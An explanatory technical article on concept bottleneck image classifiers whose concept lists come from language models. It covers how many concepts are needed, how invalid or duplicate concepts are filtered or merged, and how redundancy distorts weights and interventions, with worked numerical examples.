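# Concept bottleneck models with language-model concepts: how many concepts are enough, and how redundancy is avoided

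## What is a concept bottleneck model, and how does a language model supply its concepts?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that scores an input on a list of named concepts, such as "red beak" or "striped wings", and then predicts the label from those scores alone. The scores are the bottleneck, and because each one has a name, a person can see what the prediction was based on. An ordinary neural network identifies a bird's species using many internal numbers that have no names. For years people had to write the list of concepts by hand and label example images for each one. Since 2022, large language models have written the lists instead. A language model can keep producing concepts on request, so someone has to decide how long the list should be. Published lists for the same 200 bird species range from 32 concepts to 10,000.

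In symbols, the model is ŷ = f(g(x)). The input x is usually an image's embedding, a vector of d numbers produced by a pretrained network called the backbone. The function g turns x into k scores, one for each concept in the model's concept bank. The function f, the final layer, predicts a label ŷ from those scores alone. It is usually linear, with one weight per concept for each class. It adds up the weighted scores for each class and predicts the class with the highest total.

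### One photograph, worked through

In this example with invented numbers, a model uses a bank of three concepts to classify a photograph as one of three bird species. The photograph shows a northern cardinal, a red bird with a pointed crest, sitting in the shade with its crest half flattened.

| Concept | Score | Weight for cardinal | Weight for scarlet tanager | Weight for goldfinch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
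| red plumage | 0.9 | 2 | 2 | −3 |
| black wings | 0.6 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| pointed crest | 0.2 | 3 | −2 | −1 |
| Total | | 1.2 | 2.6 | −1.7 |

The cardinal's total is 0.9 × 2 + 0.6 × (−2) + 0.2 × 3 = 1.2. The scarlet tanager, a red bird with black wings, gets 2.6, so the model wrongly predicts a tanager. Each concept's contribution is its score times its weight, and these contributions show the reason for the error. Red plumage added 1.8 to the tanager's total, black wings added 1.2, and the crest subtracted only 0.4. Anyone can see from the photograph that the crest score is too low. Setting it to 1 changes the totals to 3.6 for the cardinal and 1.0 for the tanager. Correcting a concept score by hand and recomputing the prediction is called an intervention, and it needs no retraining.

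### What the design promised, and its price

Classifying things by named attributes is an old idea, but by the 2010s it had fallen behind networks that predict labels directly from the input. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived it in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They resized one layer of a modern network to have one unit per concept, and added a training penalty whenever a unit disagreed with the human label for its concept. They tested this on grading arthritis in knee x-rays, using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs, and on identifying bird species in CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 species that most later work on concept lists also uses.

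The bottleneck models were fairly close to standard networks in accuracy. On CUB, the best bottleneck model, which was trained on concepts and species together, misclassified 19.9% of the test birds, compared with 17.5% for a standard network. Versions trained to predict the concepts first, without regard to the species, misclassified about 24%. On the x-rays, the bottleneck models did slightly better than the standard one.

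The larger promise was that people could test and correct the model. By editing one number, a radiologist could find out exactly how the predicted grade would change if there were no bone spur. To simulate such a radiologist, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concept values with the recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a four-level scale. Such corrections only work if each score measures the concept it is named after. One x-ray model, trained with heavy weight on the final grade and little on the concepts, got slightly worse when given the true concept values.

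These models needed people to label the concepts in their training images. For CUB, crowdworkers had marked 312 yes/no attributes on every photograph, about 3.7 million answers in all. Each answer came from a single worker with no special knowledge of birds, and some would call a belly red where others called it rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species and dropped any attribute that then held for fewer than ten species, which left 112. For the x-rays, radiologists had to provide the labels. Every new task requires new labels, and Li and Huai, in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), still named the expert knowledge and labour of annotation as what keeps CBMs from wider use.

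### Letting a language model write the list

The language-model version removes the concept labels altogether. Details vary between papers, but the steps are mostly these:

1. Prompt a language model with the name of each class. Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, made up to three requests per class to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model: the most important features for recognising the thing, the things commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. The LaBo system, which Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) presented in *Language in a Bottle*, asks GPT-3 to describe the general look of the class and its colour, pattern and shape.
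2. Collect the answers into a candidate pool. LaBo gathers 500 sentences per class, and a smaller language model cuts them into short phrases, so that "The hen is brown and has a white chest" becomes "brown" and "white chest". Class names have to go, since "a cake made of carrot" explains nothing about why a picture shows carrot cake.
3. Select the concept bank from the pool. Oikarinen and colleagues filter out unsuitable entries and keep the rest, while LaBo picks a fixed quota for each class.
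4. Score every training image on every concept in the bank, using a model that can compare pictures with text.
5. Train the final layer to predict the class from those scores.

The only labels people still have to provide are the class labels, which any classifier needs. Generating the sentences cost Yang and colleagues about 20 cents per class, so covering all the birds in CUB would cost about 40 dollars. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still begins its pipeline with the request for "the most important features", now sent to GPT-3.5. In this basic form, the language model receives only the class names, not the photographs, so only the scoring step can show whether a concept is visible in the photographs.

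### Scoring a picture against a phrase

Nearly everyone uses CLIP for step 4, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has an image network and a text network, which both output vectors of the same length d (512 numbers in ViT-B/32, a common small version). OpenAI trained the two networks together on 400 million images with their accompanying texts, pulling the vectors of matching images and texts together and pushing mismatched ones apart. The vector for a photograph of a cardinal therefore ends up closer to the vector for "red bird with a crest" than to the one for "yellow taxi".

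The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two vectors (the sum of the products of their matching entries) divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which both have length 1, it is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. When all embeddings have length 1, the dot product equals the cosine similarity, so papers may use either name for the same score.

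In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) define the score of concept i as sᵢ = cos(V, Tᵢ), where V is the embedding of the image and Tᵢ is the embedding of the concept's text. Each concept is a direction in CLIP's embedding space, and its score measures how closely the image embedding aligns with that direction. The scores for a bank of k concepts are therefore k measurements of the same d-dimensional image embedding.

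Oikarinen and colleagues use CLIP less directly. They take any backbone, add a layer with one unit per concept, and train each unit so that its values across the training images follow CLIP's scores for that concept. They drop a concept if its trained unit doesn't follow those scores closely enough.

Scores of this kind are graded, whereas the crowdworkers' labels for CUB were yes or no. The difference matters in at least two ways.

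Intervening on a graded concept score is difficult because the score has no obvious correct value. CLIP scores fall in a narrow range. Yan and colleagues treat them as always positive, and in their examples a shift of 0.03 in one score was enough to correct a wrong prediction. One such score by itself doesn't show whether a bird has a red beak. Oikarinen and colleagues rescale each concept to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the training images, which helps somewhat. When their model mistook a strainer for a poke bonnet, the score for "a hat" was 2.70, far above average, and setting it to 0 corrected the prediction. Koh and colleagues had earlier faced the same problem on CUB, where most of their models passed raw scores to the final layer. They set a concept's score to the 95th percentile of its training values to mark it present, and to the 5th to mark it absent. Feeding the final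 layer probabilities between 0 and 1 instead made interventions work better, but raised the error without any intervention from 19.9% to 22.4%.

Graded scores also differ from yes/no answers in how much information they can hold. Three yes/no concepts allow eight patterns of answers, so they can separate at most eight species. A single graded score could in principle separate all 200 if each species had its own narrow range of values, but real scores are far too noisy for that. Even so, a graded score can hold more than the yes or no that the concept's name suggests, and some of the extra information may be about the label itself, which the literature calls leakage.

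How much the graded scores help in practice is less clear. Yan and colleagues kept only the 32 highest concept scores for each CUB photograph and identified 49.4% of the birds correctly. When they replaced each of those scores with 1, accuracy was 49.0%. The gap is tiny, and with 8 or 16 scores, using 1s was very slightly more accurate, though Yan and colleagues read the 32-score result as evidence that the exact values help. At least among the top scores, nearly all the useful information seems to be in which concepts are included.

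### Ten thousand concepts or thirty-two

LaBo keeps 50 concepts for each class, or 10,000 for the 200 bird species in CUB. Yan and colleagues, whose method later papers call LM4CV, use 32 concepts for all 200 species together, including "yellow head", "Broad white eyering" and "Heavy bill for crushing seeds".

With the small version of CLIP, Yang and colleagues report 71.8% accuracy on CUB for LaBo, which uses 10,000 concepts, and Yan and colleagues report 60.3% for their 32 concepts. With a larger version, ViT-L/14, the figures are 81.9% and 75.0%. The shorter list lowers accuracy by about 7 to 12 points, a real loss but a modest one for a list about 300 times shorter. Accuracy also depends on the backbone, since 32 concepts with the larger CLIP beat 10,000 with the smaller one, so it is a poor measure of a concept bank unless the backbone is held fixed.

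In *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models*, Jiang, Mehta and colleagues (2025) cite LM4CV as an example of a system with too few concepts and LaBo as an example of one with redundant concepts.

A bank with too few concepts is not sufficient, meaning it lacks the information to tell all the labels apart. If we remove "pointed crest" from the invented example and add the summer tanager, which is red all over, the cardinal and the summer tanager get much the same scores. No choice of weights in the final layer can then separate them, because those scores are its only input.

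With too many concepts, a model may classify well, but nobody can read it. LaBo's final layer for CUB has 200 × 10,000 weights, or two million. LaBo picks concepts separately for each species, so it can add a different wording of "red" for every red bird. Most of those wordings are redundant, meaning they add nothing to the rest of the bank. Redundancy also makes interventions less effective, because if a bird's redness is spread over a hundred phrases, correcting one will hardly change the total score.

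Accuracy reveals only the first failure. Jiang and colleagues observe that accuracy generally rises as concepts are added, so a researcher who looks only at accuracy has little reason to stop adding them.

### Three different counts

Depending on the paper, "number of concepts" can also mean the size of the bank, the number of concepts attached to each class, or the number used in a single prediction. The three systems compare as follows on CUB.

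| | In the bank | Per class | In the winning class's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo (Yang and colleagues) | 10,000 | 50 selected, all 10,000 weighted | 10,000 |
| LM4CV (Yan and colleagues) | 32 | no quota, all 32 weighted | 32 |
| Label-free CBM (Oikarinen and colleagues) | 211 | about 25–35 weighted | about 25–35 |

The middle column is the easiest to misread. LaBo's 50 is a quota for the selection stage. Its final layer then passes the weights through a softmax, whose outputs are always above zero, so every species has some weight on all 10,000 concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues set no quota, but they train the final layer with a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, their bank has 4,505 concepts and the final layer has about 4.5 million weights, of which only 34,550 are not zero, or about 35 per class.

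The explanation a user sees usually lists fewer concepts than any of these counts, because papers print only the largest contributions. For a photograph of a red-headed woodpecker, Oikarinen and colleagues list "a red head" first, and the absence of "a rosy breast" also counts towards the classification. Yan and colleagues print six concepts out of 32. Both systems could fairly be described as using "about 30 concepts", but a reader who wanted to check every concept would have to go through 32 in Yan and colleagues' system and 211 in Oikarinen and colleagues'.

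## What is wrong with the concept lists, and how are duplicates removed?

A language model given only a bird's name lists the bird's song, habits and history as well as its colours, and much of this doesn't show in a photograph. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) collected unsuitable entries from the CUB concept banks of label-free CBM, LaBo and VLG-CBM, a 2024 system that uses an object detector to check concepts against the images. All of these entries had passed their own system's filters.

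| System | Irrelevant | Not visible |
|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | "a Mohs hardness of 10" | "loud, rasping voice" |
| LaBo | "named after anna mary robertson, better known as grandma moses" | "song is a trill" |
| VLG-CBM | "a trackpad or mouse" | "a loud caw" |

Diamond has a Mohs hardness of 10. Debole and colleagues give examples but no count, so it isn't clear how common such entries are.

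Concepts that a photograph cannot show, such as "a loud caw", can still affect predictions. CLIP can score any photograph against any phrase, and the final layer can put weight on that score. The score may even be useful, because texts that mention cawing in CLIP's training data presumably tend to go with pictures of crows. A model can then classify crows correctly while its explanation lists a sound.

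Other entries name the class they are meant to explain. Oikarinen and colleagues generated a list for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cat, truck and automobile, and it included "a cat", "a deer" and "cars". When they trained a model on the unfiltered list, the three largest weights for the class automobile were on "cars", "car" and "a car", which makes the explanation both circular and repetitive.

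### The list changes from run to run

Language models choose their words partly at random, so repeating the same requests produces a different list. When Oikarinen and colleagues regenerated their ImageNet list, they got 4,380 concepts after filtering, compared with 4,523 the first time (elsewhere they report 4,505). Accuracy went from 71.95% to 71.89%, but the explanations changed much more. For two randomly chosen images, the models built on the two lists used noticeably different concepts and weights, though all the concepts were relevant and some, such as "toiletries", appeared in both models' explanations.

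*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* measures the overlap between five runs on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Each run made six requests per class to GPT-3.5. On average, a run produced 26.42 different concepts per class, of which 17.49 remained after filtering. For each pair of runs, the researchers matched concepts one to one when their text embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.75. They then divided the number of matches by the number of distinct concepts in the two lists combined, which gave an average of 0.48. If the two lists are equally long, about 65% of the concepts in each have a counterpart in the other.

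Running the same prompts twice can produce different concept lists, so two equally accurate models for the same task can give different reasons for the same prediction. Both sets of reasons may be correct, because most things have more recognisable features than a classifier needs. But accuracy can't show which list is right, and a fair comparison of two selection methods has to start from the same pool of candidate concepts.

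### Filtering out concepts that don't belong

Oikarinen and colleagues apply five filters in order. On CIFAR-10 these cut the list from 177 concepts to 142.

| Filter | Removes a concept if | Removed | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | it has more than 30 characters | 3 | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" |
| Class names | its text similarity to a class name is above 0.85 | 10 | "a cat", "vehicle", "truck driver" |
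| Duplicates | its text similarity to a concept already in the list is above 0.9 | 10 | "4 wheels", "the ocean" |
| Presence | its five highest CLIP scores average below a cut-off, here 0.25 | 7 | "passengers", "long legs" |
| Trainability | its trained unit has a similarity to CLIP's scores below 0.45 | 5 | "a coffee mug", "a wheel" |

The presence filter is meant to remove concepts that don't appear in the images, but it only tests whether CLIP scores them highly. It removed "long legs" for a dataset with many horses and deer, probably because CLIP scores run low on such tiny images. On CUB, with a cut-off of 0.26, it kept "a loud, harsh cry", even though a sound can't appear in an image.

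Oikarinen and colleagues tested what each filter contributes by switching them off one at a time on ImageNet. The list had 9,087 concepts with no filters and 4,380 with all of them. Removing the duplicate filter lengthened the list most, to 6,515 concepts. Accuracy stayed between 71.88% and 71.93% when they removed any of the other filters, but fell to 70.90% without the duplicate filter. They suspect that their training algorithm struggled with so many concepts, and they couldn't make that model as sparse as the others. They had never expected the filters to raise accuracy, and they set most of the cut-offs by trial and error, looking for readable explanations.

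Li and Huai instead use data to set a cut-off. GPT-3 lists candidate concepts for each class. Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts phrases, then searches each training image for its class's candidates and returns a confidence between 0 and 1 for each one it finds. The method keeps a concept for an image if the confidence is at least 1 − λ, with the same λ for all images. Li and Huai describe this as measuring the uncertainty of the language model's annotations, but the confidence comes from the detector, not from GPT-3.

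To choose λ, they set aside 20% of the training images and compute three losses on them:

- The discriminability loss is 1 minus a ratio. The numerator adds up the similarities between the image and the kept concepts, and the denominator adds up its similarities to all the concepts of the other classes.
- The coverage loss is the average distance from each candidate of the class to the nearest kept concept.
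- The diversity loss is 1 minus the summed distances between pairs of kept concepts, divided by the same sum over all candidates of the class.

None of the three losses rises as λ grows and more concepts are included. The user sets a ceiling α for each loss, and Li and Huai use 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2. For each loss, the method finds the smallest λ at which the average over the N held-out images is at most α − (1 − α)/N. It then uses the largest of the three λs. The subtracted term is a small safety margin, about 0.0007 for a ceiling of 0.2 and roughly 1,200 held-out CUB images. With this margin, a theorem guarantees that the expected loss on a new image from the same source stays below the ceiling. The guarantee applies to averages over images, so it doesn't establish that any particular concept is present.

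In one example, the filter removed "yellow eyes", which GPT-3 had listed but the bird in the photograph didn't have. It also removed "dark grey plumage", which Li and Huai say the diversity criterion identified as redundant. Their formula rules out that explanation, because adding a concept to the kept set can never reduce the summed distances, even if the new concept is a copy of an old one. The diversity requirement can therefore only add concepts. "Dark grey plumage" must have been removed because the detector's confidence was too low, and two paraphrases that the detector finds with high confidence will both stay. On CUB, the denominator of the discriminability formula covers the concepts of 199 other species, which should put the loss close to 1 whatever the method keeps, but the reported losses are no higher than 0.7. Presumably the code uses an average instead of the sum in the formula.

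In their tests, the full method reached 75.5% on CUB, compared with 74.4% for VLG-CBM and 63.4% for LaBo. The method also pastes image patches that show rare concepts into other training pictures, so the filter accounts for only part of the improvement. For the species each model classified worst, accuracy was 25.0% with the pasting and 20.0% without it, the same as VLG-CBM.

### Three kinds of redundancy

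Even a list of entirely valid concepts can repeat itself, in three different ways.

Two concepts can mean the same thing, like "a gasoline station" and "a gas station". Comparing their text is enough to find such pairs, without any images.

Concepts with different meanings can also behave the same way on the data. In CIFAR-10, deer and horses are the animals with hooves and also the animals with long necks. Scores for "hooves" and "long neck" could therefore rise and fall together, and a model would then gain little from having both. Adding cows to the dataset would separate the two concepts, because cows have hooves but not long necks. Comparing the concepts' text can't reveal this kind of redundancy, because it depends on the dataset.

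Finally, the same concept can come up for many classes. A language model that answers questions about 200 birds one at a time will mention brown wings repeatedly. The repetition is harmless if the bank stores "brown wings" once and each class can put its own weight on it. The CIFAR-100 runs in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* kept 17.49 concepts per class, which would make 1,749 if classes shared none. The bank in the paper's main experiments has 892, presumably because classes share many concepts. Repetition becomes a problem when the bank stores a separate version of a concept for each class, as LaBo's can.

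### What duplicates do to the weights

Suppose a bank contains both "winged" and "has wings", and the two always get the same score s. If their weights for the class "bird" are w₁ and w₂, together they add w₁s + w₂s = (w₁ + w₂)s to that class's total. Only the sum of the weights affects predictions, so the training images can't determine how it is divided between the two concepts.

Suppose the two weights add up to 2. In one photograph the bird has folded its wings, and both concepts score 0.2. A user sees the wings and corrects the score to 1. The table shows the two concepts' combined contribution to the total for "bird" under three ways of dividing the weight between them.

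| Weight of "winged" | Weight of "has wings" | Before correction | Both corrected | Only "winged" corrected | Only "has wings" corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | −3 | 0.4 | 2 | 4.4 | −2 |

Without interventions, these three models make identical predictions on every photograph, but their explanations differ. With weights of 2 and 0, having wings seems irrelevant to being a bird, and with weights of 5 and −3, it seems to be evidence that the animal is not a bird. The weights therefore don't show how important a concept is.

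Duplicates also interfere with interventions. If the weights are equal, correcting only one of the two concepts raises the total by 0.8 instead of 1.6. With weights of 5 and −3, a user who correctly marks the bird as having wings, but only on the concept with the negative weight, makes the model less likely to call it a bird. To avoid these problems, the user would have to know that the duplicate exists and correct it too.

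Most systems penalize large weights when they train the final layer, which narrows the choice of weights but doesn't settle it. An L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which is 2, 2 and 8 for the three rows. It rules out 5 and −3 but is the same for 2 and 0 as for 1 and 1. When the two scores differ very slightly, an L1 penalty tends to keep the concept that fits the training images slightly better and set the other's weight to zero. A different sample of images could reverse the choice. An L2 penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which is 4, 2 and 34, so it is lowest for the equal division.

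Oikarinen and colleagues use the elastic net, which mixes L1 and L2 penalties, with 99% of the mix on L1. For exact duplicates, the remaining 1% is enough to favor equal weights, so both concepts stay in the model. This is consistent with their unfiltered CIFAR-10 model, where "cars", "car" and "a car" all kept large weights.

It is safer to remove duplicates before using an L1 penalty to select concepts. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) does this for a model that sorts images down a decision tree, with a separate small bank of concepts at each branching point. For each bank, it first discards concepts that contain class names or repeat another concept's meaning. It then fits a classifier with an L1 penalty and ranks the remaining concepts by the sum of their absolute weights over all classes. If duplicates remained, a concept with a total weight of 10 could appear as two concepts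 with weights of 5 each, and both might rank too low to be kept.

### Comparing the texts

The duplicate filter of Oikarinen and colleagues measures the similarity between concepts with two text encoders, CLIP's and one trained on ordinary sentences, and uses a cut-off of 0.9. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses the same filter. *Concepts in Motion* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) applies the same cut-off to concepts for classifying videos, but uses only a CLIP-type text encoder.

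The filter removed ten concepts from the CIFAR-10 list. Some were duplicates, such as "4 wheels", which repeated "four wheels", and "the ocean", which repeated "the sea". But the filter also removed concepts that added detail, such as "large, bulging eyes" because the list already had "large eyes", and "a large, muscular body" because it had "a large body". Bulging eyes are a good way to recognise a frog, which is one of the ten classes. The order of the list can also affect the result, because the filter compares each concept with those already accepted and so keeps whichever version comes first.

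### Comparing the scores

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, look for duplicates in the scores instead of the texts. They also show the language model some pictures. Their system, PS-CBM, builds its bank as follows:

1. For each class, choose four varied training images. Start with a random one, then keep adding the image whose CLIP embedding is farthest from those already chosen. For noisy datasets, choose all four at random.
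2. Show the images to GPT-4o along with a text prompt, and ask twice for distinctive features that are visible. Combine the answers, remove exact repeats, and record which classes each concept came from.
3. Score every training image on every concept with CLIP. Drop a concept if its four highest scores among the images of its class average 0.20 or less.
4. For each concept, list its scores over all the training images. Compute the cosine similarity between every pair of lists, and treat two concepts as near-duplicates if it is above a merge threshold.
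5. Find the concept with the most near-duplicates. Keep it, delete the near-duplicates, and give it all the classes they came from. Repeat with the remaining concepts until none are left.
6. For each class, keep at most K exclusive concepts, meaning concepts that belong to that class alone.

Step 5 can delete two concepts that aren't near-duplicates of each other if both are near-duplicates of the one it keeps. The remaining name then stands for all three concepts, which may differ slightly in meaning.

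The results on CIFAR-10 look sensible. "Two wings" and "a tail" apply to several classes, "headlights" to cars and trucks, and "a beak" only to birds. This partial sharing is the main idea of PS-CBM. Zhao and colleagues compared it with giving every class its own concepts and with making all classes share all concepts, keeping the rest of the system the same. Partial sharing had the best accuracy and the best score on their combined measure of accuracy and size.

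Zhao and colleagues also varied K, the cap on exclusive concepts per class. Accuracy rose sharply when K went from 0 to 1 and levelled off after 2. They conclude that a class benefits from a few features of its own, which is plausible, but the way PS-CBM labels its training images suggests another explanation. The concept layer learns from yes/no labels, and an image gets a yes only if its CLIP score is above 0.20 and its class is on the concept's list of classes. For a concept exclusive to one species, every photograph of another species therefore gets a no, even if the feature is plainly visible. The concept layer learns something close to "is it this species?", whatever the concept is called. One such detector per class would raise accuracy even if the names were meaningless, which would be a form of leakage. Varying K doesn't show which explanation is right. Exclusive concepts aren't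 always necessary, though. For a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, Zhao and colleagues set K to 0 with the larger version of CLIP, and the model still reached 99.5% accuracy.

The labels also seem to explain another of their results. Raising the score threshold from 0.15 to 0.20 removed only 3 of 548 concepts on average, but it increased mean accuracy over eleven datasets from 76.1% to 78.4%. Removing three concepts can hardly account for that gain. The threshold also decides which images are labeled yes for a concept, so the improvement probably came from cleaner labels. At 0.30, 145 concepts remained and accuracy fell to 57.6%.

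On CUB, PS-CBM reaches 70.1% accuracy with RN50, an older version of CLIP, and 85.3% with ViT-L/14. LaBo gets 66.8% and 82.0%, and a linear classifier trained on the CLIP embeddings, with no concepts, gets 67.4% and 84.5%. PS-CBM's banks average 545 concepts over the eleven datasets with RN50 and 497 with ViT-L/14, while LaBo's average about 8,000. Merging may not be the main reason PS-CBM is more accurate than LaBo with far fewer concepts, because PS-CBM also uses a newer language model, example images and a trained concept layer, none of which LaBo has.

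### Why the merge threshold is almost 1

Zhao and colleagues choose the merge threshold separately for each dataset, from 0.9996, 0.9997, 0.9998 and 0.9999. These values are much higher than the 0.9 that others use for texts because CLIP scores fall in a narrow range. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (Bénard, Arfib and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scores for a given concept and dataset typically vary only between about 0.1 and 0.3. When all the scores are positive and close to their average, any two lists of scores point in almost the same direction.

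Three photographs might score 0.20, 0.22 and 0.24 on one concept, and 0.24, 0.22 and 0.20 on another. The photographs rank in opposite orders on the two concepts, and the correlation between the scores is −1, but their cosine similarity is 0.1444/0.1460, or 0.989. A cosine similarity threshold of 0.9 would merge the two concepts.

More generally, if two lists both have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and their correlation is ρ, then

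cosine similarity = (μ² + ρσ²)/(μ² + σ²) = 1 − (1 − ρ)σ²/(μ² + σ²).

With a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.02, σ²/(μ² + σ²) is about 0.01, so two uncorrelated concepts have a cosine similarity of 0.990. The thresholds of 0.9996 and 0.9999 correspond to correlations of about 0.96 and 0.99, which are reasonable cutoffs for near-duplicates.

The correlation that a cosine threshold corresponds to depends on the spread of the scores. If the standard deviation is 0.01, a threshold of 0.9996 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.84, so PS-CBM merges concepts more readily when their scores vary little. Subtracting each concept's mean before computing the cosine would avoid this, because the cosine would then equal the correlation. Oikarinen and colleagues do subtract the mean when they check whether a trained unit follows CLIP's scores.

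### When one concept is a function of another

All of these methods remove duplicates before training the final layer. Bénard and colleagues argue that a linear final layer is itself a reason models include unnecessary concepts. The evidence for a class often doesn't increase linearly with a concept's score, and a linear layer can compensate by combining correlated concepts.

As an invented example, let s be the score for "red plumage", rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and suppose that the evidence for a cardinal grows as s². The bank also contains "scarlet feathers", whose score is u = (s + s²)/2. A linear layer can't square a score, but it can compute s² as 2u − s by giving "scarlet feathers" a weight of 2 and "red plumage" a weight of −1. The predictions are perfect, but the explanation counts red plumage as evidence against a cardinal. A final layer that could fit a curve would need only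 one of the two concepts.

Bénard and colleagues build such a layer. For each class they train gradient-boosted trees, which are many small decision trees whose outputs are added together. They then use the Hoeffding decomposition to split the resulting function into a sum of simpler ones, most of which depend on only one or two concepts. The split is unique because a function of several concepts must average zero once the scores of any smaller group of them are fixed, so it can't contain anything that a simpler function could express. A concept gets a function of its own only if it has information about the class that the other concepts lack.

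Suppose that in the cardinal example "scarlet feathers" also varies a little independently of "red plumage", while the evidence still depends only on s. The decomposition then gives "red plumage" the curve s², apart from a constant, and gives "scarlet feathers" nothing. In practice the functions are estimates and are rarely exactly zero. The method therefore drops concepts whose functions account for less than a set share of the variation in the class's total. It adjusts that share until the desired number of concepts remains, then retrains the trees on only those concepts. Bénard and colleagues report that this works better than sparse linear models.

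The small independent variation is essential because the uniqueness theorem assumes that every combination of scores, within the range each concept covers, occurs with at least some minimum frequency. If one score is an exact function of another, most combinations never occur, and the theorem doesn't apply. For "winged" and "has wings", the method would have to divide one curve between two identical scores, and any division would give the same predictions, as with the linear weights. Paraphrases like these therefore still have to be removed before training.

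## At what size do random words classify as well as real concepts?

After duplicates are removed, a natural size for the bank is between log₂ n concepts, where n is the number of classes, and d concepts, where d is the length of the embedding. For CUB and the small version of CLIP, that means 8 to 512 concepts. The lower limit applies only to yes/no concepts. At the upper limit, meaningless words classify almost as well as real concepts, so accuracy at that size can't show whether a bank is good.

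### Where log₂ n comes from

Since k yes/no concepts allow 2ᵏ patterns of answers, separating n species requires 2ᵏ ≥ n, or k ≥ log₂ n. For 200 species, log₂ 200 is about 7.64, so the minimum is eight concepts. A linear final layer can identify the species from these answers by giving each species one point for every answer that matches its own pattern, so that only the right species scores eight.

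Eight concepts are enough to identify one of 200 species only if each concept holds for about half the species, and most real concepts are much narrower. A concept that holds for a fraction p of the species gives −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits of information. That is 1 bit when p is one half, but only 0.29 bits when the concept holds for 10 of the 200 species. Identifying a species takes 7.64 bits, so it would take at least 27 concepts that narrow.

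Concepts can separate classes without meaning anything. *Fundamental limits of distributed multiclass classification from simple binary decisions* (2026) treats each class as a single point in a high-dimensional space and separates the points with randomly placed boundaries, each of which acts as a meaningless yes/no concept. Two given points fall on the same side of a random boundary about half the time, so N boundaries fail to separate them with probability of about 2⁻ᴺ. To separate all K points with a failure probability of at most δ, 2 log₂ K + log₂(1/δ) boundaries are enough. For 200 points and a 1% risk of failure, this gives 22 boundaries.

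Classifying birds takes more attributes in practice than in theory, because photographs of one species vary and people make mistakes when they label them. Yan and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the crowdworkers' yes/no answers for CUB. It identified 4.02% of the birds with eight attributes, the theoretical minimum, and 47.38% with all 312. They had picked the eight by how confident the workers were, not by how well the attributes separate species, so a better eight surely exist. But even with all 312, the classifier got more than half the birds wrong.

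### Two graded scores can separate any number of classes

The limit of log₂ n doesn't apply to graded scores. Suppose a bank has two concepts, and the typical scores of the n species are spaced evenly around a circle. Species j has the scores (cos θⱼ, sin θⱼ), where θⱼ = 360° × j/n. Let the final layer use those same two numbers as the weights for species j. For a photograph of species j, the total for species i is then

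cos θᵢ cos θⱼ + sin θᵢ sin θⱼ = cos(θᵢ − θⱼ).

This total equals 1 for the right species and is smaller for every other one, so two concepts can separate any number of species. If the final layer can also add a constant to each total, one concept is enough. A species with typical score c then gets the total 2cs − c², where s is the photograph's score, and this total is highest for the species whose c is closest to s.

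The circle works only if the scores are very precise. With 200 species on it, the right species gets a total of 1 and its neighbours get 0.9995. If the circle is shrunk to fit CLIP's usual range of 0.1 to 0.3, an error of 0.0016 in the scores is enough to change the prediction. Yan and colleagues used a shift of 0.03, almost 20 times larger, to correct wrong predictions.

Still, graded concept scores do exceed the accuracy limit for yes/no concepts. Four yes/no concepts allow 16 patterns, so a model that uses them can predict at most 16 of the 200 species. Because the species have similar numbers of photographs, its accuracy can't exceed about 8%. Yan and colleagues reached 12.98% with four GPT-3 concepts scored by CLIP.

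The number of concepts needed depends on how accurate the concept scores are. With eight concepts, Yan and colleagues identified 24.28% of the birds using CLIP's RN50 version, 31.67% using ViT-B/32, and 49.84% using the much larger Open-CLIP ViT-H-14. A formula based only on the number of classes can't predict these differences.

### Random words at the upper end

Yan and colleagues tested how much the meaning of concepts matters by replacing GPT-3's concepts with phrases of one to five words drawn at random from the English vocabulary. They built the rest of the model as usual. On CUB, 512 random phrases did about as well as 512 GPT-3 concepts. Cutting the number of phrases to 256 made little difference, but with 64, accuracy fell sharply.

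They found the same pattern on eight datasets. The table gives the accuracy for four of them.

| Dataset | 4 random | 4 from GPT-3 | 512 random | 512 from GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 2.42% | 12.98% | 64.79% | 67.64% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.17% | 16.13% | 77.40% | 77.55% |
| Stanford Cars | 5.06% | 13.41% | 75.09% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet animals | 3.78% | 8.81% | 75.12% | 75.75% |

At the largest bottleneck sizes, the gap between GPT-3 concepts and random words is under three points on all eight datasets, and it is widest on CUB. At the smallest sizes, the GPT-3 concepts are far ahead, but their meaning may not be the only reason. Yan and colleagues chose those concepts with a search method that uses the class labels, and choosing well matters most when only a few concepts are used.

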